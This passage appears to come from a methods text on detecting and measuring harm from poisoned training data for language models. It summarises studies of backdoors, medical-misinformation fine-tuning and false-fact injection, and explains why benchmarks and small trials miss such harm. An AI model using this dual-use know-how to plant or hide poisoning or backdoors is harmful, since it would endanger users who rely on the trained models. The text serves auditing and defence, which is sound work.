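With prose, one can always argue that the cosine similarity missed a change in meaning and that this change caused the harm. Code allows a stricter check because we can run both versions. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) added short fragments to Java functions that use computing time but don't affect the results. They altered 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used library, and it still passed all of its 57,764 tests. In a separate collection of code, a program that looks for common coding faults, a rough counterpart to a grammar checker, raised the same alerts for the clean and altered versions.

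The researchers then fine-tuned models on 100,000 Java functions, 10 per cent of which they had altered. Each score is the share of programming tasks for which a model's first attempt passed every test.

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Clean code | 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval-X | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, MBPP | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval-X | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
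| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, HumanEval-X | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The DeepSeek model performed worse after fine-tuning than before, while CodeLlama-7B-Instruct only missed the improvement that clean code would have brought. HumanEval-X has 164 Java tasks, so each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points. The fall from 0.38 to 0.20 is much larger than that error, but the smaller differences for CodeLlama-7B are less certain.

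A control experiment shows that the amount of altered text can explain little of this harm. Xiao and colleagues placed fragments from the same collection inside conditions that are never true, so the fragments could never run. DeepSeek-Coder scored 0.38 when 10 per cent of the functions were altered this way, the same as after clean training, and 0.35 when every suitable function was altered. Word overlap with the clean original would be similar for the control and the poisoning, since both consist mainly of the same inserted fragments.

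Xiao and colleagues attribute the harm to placing the fragments in code that runs. But training doesn't run the code, so the model can only learn from differences in the text. A simpler possibility is that the impossible condition acts as a label. A model could learn to produce the fragments only after such conditions. Without the label, the fragments would look like a normal part of any function.

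The study shows that the model reproduced the fragments. About 95 per cent of one kind of inserted statement occurred in programs that failed their tests, but about 80 per cent of all the model's programs failed. The control experiment is therefore better evidence about the cause than this association.

### The reply that the checks measure readability

The researchers could object that they never meant similarity or fluency to show that text is safe to train on. They want text that stays useful to people but harms models trained on it, and the checks address only its usefulness to people. This objection is fair when an owner is protecting data, because the method is then supposed to produce both high similarity and a large loss of accuracy.

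The reply is strongest where people also judged the text. In the PART study, 31 participants made 62 comparisons between original and altered traces, and most found the two about equally informative. Ma and colleagues had no human readers judge their text. Their rewriting aimed for technical language that non-specialists would struggle to follow, and a language model is a poor substitute for such readers. Xiao and colleagues showed that people can still run the altered code, but they did not ask programmers whether the extra statements made it harder to read.

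The reply doesn't help an auditor, though. Accepting a dataset for training because it reads well is the same kind of unsupported inference that Baumgärtner and colleagues made when they concluded from high similarity that filters fail.

A high cosine similarity is not enough, even for human readers, when the facts matter, as Frias's reversed drug instruction showed. TextCloak also rewrote medical exam questions. The raters saw both versions of each question and its answer, so they could check whether the question still fitted the answer, but they examined only 20 of the 1,200 medical questions in the training set.

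## Measuring harm by training

The direct way to measure downstream harm is to train one copy of a model on the clean dataset and another on the altered dataset, then compare the results. This takes far more computation than any of the four checks.

### The matched comparison

1. Choose the starting model, the settings and the tests before seeing any results. The settings should match the training that the dataset is meant for.
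2. Train the model on the clean dataset and, from the same starting point, on the altered one.
3. Train it again on the rewrite control, with harmless paraphrases in place of the same share of texts.
4. Repeat all three with several seeds. A seed is the number from which the software derives its random choices, such as the order of the texts.
5. Test every model on clean data that none of them saw in training, in either version.

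The harm is the error of the model trained on the altered text minus the error of the model trained on the clean text. The same subtraction for the model trained on the rewrite control shows how much of that harm ordinary rewriting would have caused.

"The same settings" can mean the same number of passes through the dataset or the same number of tokens. If the altered texts are 20 per cent longer, three passes involve 20 per cent more tokens. Keeping the number of passes fixed shows what would happen to a developer who used the altered dataset without knowing it had been altered, while fixing the number of tokens separates the effect of the content from that of the extra training.

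The model before training is a poor substitute for the clean-trained model as a baseline for measuring harm. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on answers about 1,000 hospital patients. One question was whether the patient should have the Covid-19 vaccine, and the poisoned answers argued against it. Tested on other patients, Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine in 8.0 per cent of cases before fine-tuning, 86.6 per cent after clean fine-tuning and 2.5 per cent after poisoned fine-tuning. The poison appears to lower the rate by only 5.5 percentage points when the baseline is the original model, but by 84.1 points when it is the clean-trained model.

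Error can mean the share of wrong answers or the loss on held-out text, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Loss changes even when the model's confidence shifts too little to change its answer, so it often needs fewer test items. But because loss is averaged over tokens, it can hide narrow damage. If the loss on one token in 10,000 rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005.

### Intervals for the difference

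Suppose the clean-trained model answers 72 per cent of 500 test questions correctly and the other model 68 per cent. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.72 × 0.28/500 + 0.68 × 0.32/500) = 0.029

and the 95 per cent interval for the harm runs from about −2 to 10 points. No harm at all is compatible with this result.

But both models answered the same questions, and the ones that both got right or both got wrong contribute nothing to the difference. Suppose they disagree on 80 questions, with the clean-trained model right on b = 50 of them and the other model right on c = 30. With n = 500 questions, the paired standard error is

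√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n = √79.2 ÷ 500 = 0.018

The interval shrinks to about 0.5 to 7.5 points, which excludes zero. Computing this interval requires each model's answer to every question, so all the answers are worth saving.

Both intervals apply only to two particular trained models. If we trained them again with another seed, the difference might be 1 point or 7. Suppose five pairs of runs, each pair sharing a seed, give differences of 4.0, 1.0, 6.6, −0.6 and 4.0 points. The mean is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so the standard error is 2.8/√5 = 1.26. For five values, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from −0.5 to 6.5. The first pair looked like evidence of harm when we compared its answers question by question, but the interval for all five pairs includes zero, so the harm is uncertain.

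The interval from five seeds doesn't account for the choice of the 500 questions. To include it, we can resample both the seeds and the questions, as we did with documents for grammar-error rates. Five seeds are too few for this to work well, so the interval will be somewhat too narrow.

Detecting smaller harms takes many more seeds. If the standard deviation between pairs is 2.8 points, we need about nine pairs of runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true harm of 3 points, and about 65 pairs for a harm of 1 point. Finding "no significant harm" with two or three seeds is therefore weak evidence that there is none. To claim that any harm is negligible, we need an equivalence margin here too, such as 2 points of accuracy.

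### What each test can reveal

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, had Qwen3-14B answer 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. He made nine altered versions of the answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each with identical settings. Three versions contained only paraphrases, so they can serve as a rewrite control. In three others, plausible wrong answers replaced some of the originals. (The table leaves out two versions that cut long answers short, with little effect.)

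| Training answers | Mathematics | Code | Conversation (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Paraphrased, three strengths | 63.4–69.4% | 90.2–92.7% | 8.08–8.41 |
| 5% wrong | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 |
| 15% wrong | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 |
| 30% wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 |

After poisoning, the mathematics scores are all within the range that paraphrasing produced, but the conversation scores are all below their corresponding range and fall steadily as the dose rises. Testing only mathematics and code would have missed the harm from wrong answers. The steady fall is more persuasive than any single score, because the conversation test has only 80 questions and Jiang gives one score per dataset, without intervals. The model that judged the conversations was also the student's starting point.

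Paraphrasing also did some harm. It cut the teacher's code score by 9 to 12 per cent when applied to the teacher's own test answers, apparently because it broke working programs.

Removing the reasoning from the training answers more than halved the student's mathematics score and slightly raised its code score. Jiang takes this as evidence that students need worked steps to learn mathematics. But the same removal also cut the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. Deleting the reasoning should not change a correct final answer, so the procedure may also have lost or garbled many of the answers, which may partly explain the drop in the student's mathematics score.

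A model's test score can improve after poisoning. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pre-training of Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 facts. A set share of the texts contained a false answer, such as Marseille as the capital of France. The models gave the false answer in 5 to 9 per cent of cases when 10 per cent of the texts were false, in 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and in over 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were false.

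Results on other tests were mixed. Scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test that asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell at every dose. Two tests related to truthfulness and helpfulness mostly showed no significant change, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a formal logic test rose. Clean training of the same length caused only a modest fall on HellaSwag and no gain in logic, so the false texts seem to have caused the larger HellaSwag drop and the logic gain. Averaging the scores from all these tests could have hidden both changes.

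The size of the gain in logic is less clear. Churina and colleagues report an effect size of 14.3, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation. A rise of 1.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.1 between repeated measurements would give about the same figure, so a huge effect size can correspond to a small improvement.

The timing of the test also matters, because the models' preferences often stayed stable for a long time and then switched abruptly. When all the texts were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of some 12,000 training steps, so a shorter trial might have missed it. Early in training, the models produced fluent explanations for their false answers. One was that the atomic number of helium is 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". Later, many explanations broke down into repetition, although long training on such a narrow set of texts might cause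 some of that even if the texts were true.

Medical benchmarks gave a reassuring picture of models that had learned dangerous advice. Yang and colleagues trained separate versions of GPT-4o for three tasks, using either clean or poisoned answers. After poisoning, recommendations of the vaccine fell from 99.5 to 20.4 per cent, and recommendations of a dangerous drug combination rose from 0.5 to 60.2 per cent. For MRI scans, recommendations rose from 45.5 to 97.0 per cent. Here are the same models' scores on three public tests of medical knowledge, after clean and then poisoned training:

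| Task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 81.9 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 62.3 |
| Drugs | 80.8 → 80.2 | 73.1 → 71.7 | 67.7 → 61.2 |
| Medical tests | 80.2 → 81.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 64.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the poison had little or no effect on general medical ability. Two of their results suggest otherwise, since the falls of 3.7 points on MedMCQA and 6.5 on PubMedQA are each more than three standard errors from zero. The PubMedQA fall is weaker evidence because the three clean-trained models already differ from one another by up to 6.1 points on that test. They differ by only 1.2 on MedMCQA, so the model trained on the vaccination poison probably did lose some knowledge. Still, nobody could infer from a loss of 3.7 points that this model now advises most patients against a vaccine.

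Much smaller amounts of poisoned text can have the same kind of effect. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001 per cent of the training tokens. According to this second-hand account, harmful completions rose by 4.8 per cent while benchmark scores stayed the same.

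*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) mixed ten poisoned examples of creative writing into 1,000 clean examples of other tasks. The poisoned examples mentioned a chosen target (a year, animal, place or name). The researchers then counted how often the trained models mentioned the target when asked for a poem. Under the most effective of 16 kinds of poisoning, the rate exceeded 70 per cent in 11 of 12 models. The average over all 16 kinds was 38.8 per cent. On unrelated tasks, the models mentioned the target in fewer than 0.5 per cent of answers on average.

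Standard benchmark scores changed by an average of 1.0 point and never by more than 3.4. But these changes are measured from the original models, so a gain from the clean examples could have offset a loss from the poison. The poem results also need a baseline, at least when the target was a whole category. A model trained on clean text may well mention an animal in a poem, and we would have to subtract the rate at which it does so to measure the harm.

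The dose of 1 per cent is misleadingly low because the clean examples included no creative writing of the targeted kinds, so every example of those tasks was poisoned. Ten poisoned poems might have had much less effect in a dataset with hundreds of ordinary ones. Training the models to predict the instructions as well as the answers, instead of the answers alone, substantially reduced the effect.

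### Building a test from the differences

Anyone who has both the clean and altered texts can write test questions about the exact points where they differ, since those differences show what the model might have learned. This is better than choosing from a list of public benchmarks. For the museum notices, we would ask about opening hours.

Churina and colleagues measured a model's preference between a true and a false answer directly:

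preference = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

For example, if the model gives "nine" a probability of 0.6 and "five" a probability of 0.1, the preference is ln 6 = 1.8. If training on the altered notices changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.4, the preference falls to −0.7. This measure detects a shift before the answer changes. The two answers should have the same number of tokens, because each additional token lowers an answer's probability.

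It helps to ask each question in several ways. When Churina and colleagues asked about their poisoned facts in English, the models increasingly gave the false answer. In Russian, accuracy also fell, but the models more often gave an unclear answer instead of the false one.

### Small stand-in models

Fine-tuning a model with a few billion parameters on 10,000 texts takes little enough compute to repeat many times. Pre-training takes much more, about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations by a common rule of thumb. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens would need about 2 × 10²² operations, while a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁰. Ten runs of the small model would use about 6 per cent of the compute needed for one run of the large one.

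The evidence that small models can stand in for large ones is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that after poisoned fine-tuning, Llama-2 7B recommended the vaccine in 1.5 per cent of cases and Llama-2 70B in 2.5 per cent, although the original models had recommended it in 94.0 and 8.0 per cent. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability in models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. But the gain in logic that Churina and colleagues observed at 7 billion parameters was absent at 3 billion, and on one test TextCloak's rewritten questions did far less harm to Qwen3-14B than to Qwen3-8B.

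Training a small model is therefore more reliable for testing whether a specific lesson can be learned from the text than for estimating how many benchmark points the intended model will lose. The small model should come from the same family as the intended model and go through the same stage of training. Training two or three sizes shows whether the harm grows, shrinks or becomes a benefit as size increases, though a trend across three small models may not hold for a much larger one.

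Shrinking the dataset also means we can't keep both the number and the share of poisoned texts the same. Suppose 250 texts out of 155 million are poisoned, and the trial uses a hundredth of the data. Keeping the share leaves two or three poisoned texts, far fewer than the nearly constant number needed to create a backdoor in the pre-training experiments. The trial would show no harm, but the full model might still have the backdoor. Keeping all 250 makes the share a hundred times higher, which may exaggerate any harm that depends on the share. If we don't know whether the harm depends on the number or the share, we need to run both trials.

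### Influence functions

A matched comparison shows that the altered dataset is harmful but not which texts cause the harm. Researchers could look for them by removing one text at a time and retraining, but 10,000 texts would require 10,000 training runs. Influence functions, a statistical tool that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect of removing each text without retraining.

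Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n texts. For a training text z and a test example t, removing z changes the loss on t by approximately

(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which shows how the loss on z responds to small changes in each parameter. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss on the other texts rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A negative result means removing z would lower the loss on t, so z is harmful by this test.

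A model with one parameter shows both the use and the weakness of the method. The model predicts a single number θ, with loss ½(θ − z)², and is trained on 2, 3, 4 and 11. The best θ is their average, 5, and H is 1. For a test value of 3, the loss is ½(5 − 3)² = 2 and the gradient is 5 − 3 = 2.

| Removed value | Gradient | Estimated change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
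| 2 | 3 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| 11 | −6 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

The method correctly identifies 11 as the harmful value and ranks the others correctly, but it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. The estimate for 11 would take the loss from 2 to −1, which is impossible. The formula assumes that removing a text moves the parameters only slightly.

The approximation is less accurate for language models. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would also have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so any practical method must replace it with something much simpler. Even then, computing a gradient for every training text takes about as much computation as another pass through the data.

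Poisoned texts also tend to come in groups that train the same behaviour. If 250 texts plant a backdoor, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each may have a small influence. Adding up their influences doesn't solve this when the effect has a threshold. In the pre-training experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few for a backdoor. Removing 150 of 250 might therefore eliminate nearly all the harm, while a sum of equal influences would predict that 40 per cent remained.

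The most serious limit for anyone looking for unknown poison is that the results depend on the choice of test example. In the toy model, testing on 11 instead of 3 would make 11 the most helpful training value. An investigator who has seen a model recommend a dangerous drug combination can use that answer as the test example and search for the training texts that most support it. Without a known symptom, the investigator has no obvious test example.

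Signs of poisoning in the trained model have similar limits. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B by training a small set of added parameters, and found that the largest parameter values tended to be higher when more of the data was poisoned. But they note that it is hard to tell whether a model's values are unusual without a model trained on clean data for comparison. Rewording the prompts reduced the success of the poisoning by an average of 43 per cent in GPT-4o and 17 per cent in Llama, so answers that change with the wording could be a warning sign. When the poisoned training data included reworded prompts, the reduction was only 10 per cent in GPT-4o and disappeared in Llama.

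### Behaviour behind an unknown trigger

Training with more seeds or more models doesn't help find a backdoor if the test prompts never contain its trigger. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 prompts. We can then be 95 per cent confident that its rate of harmful answers is below about 0.1 per cent on prompts drawn in the same way. But if none of the 3,000 prompts contains the trigger, the model could still give a harmful answer every time the trigger appears.

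Finding the trigger by trial and error is generally infeasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and the trigger need not be a phrase at all. The harmful response may be just as hard to recognise, for example if it is a program with a subtle security flaw.

Having both the clean and altered versions of each text narrows the search for a trigger considerably. We can list the words and phrases that occur more often in the altered texts, insert each into a few hundred test prompts, and compare the answers of the two trained models. This would probably find a trigger that is a rare word or fixed phrase, but it could miss one that is spread over many small differences in style or works only when two phrases occur together. An auditor without the clean dataset can't make this list or train the clean model for comparison.
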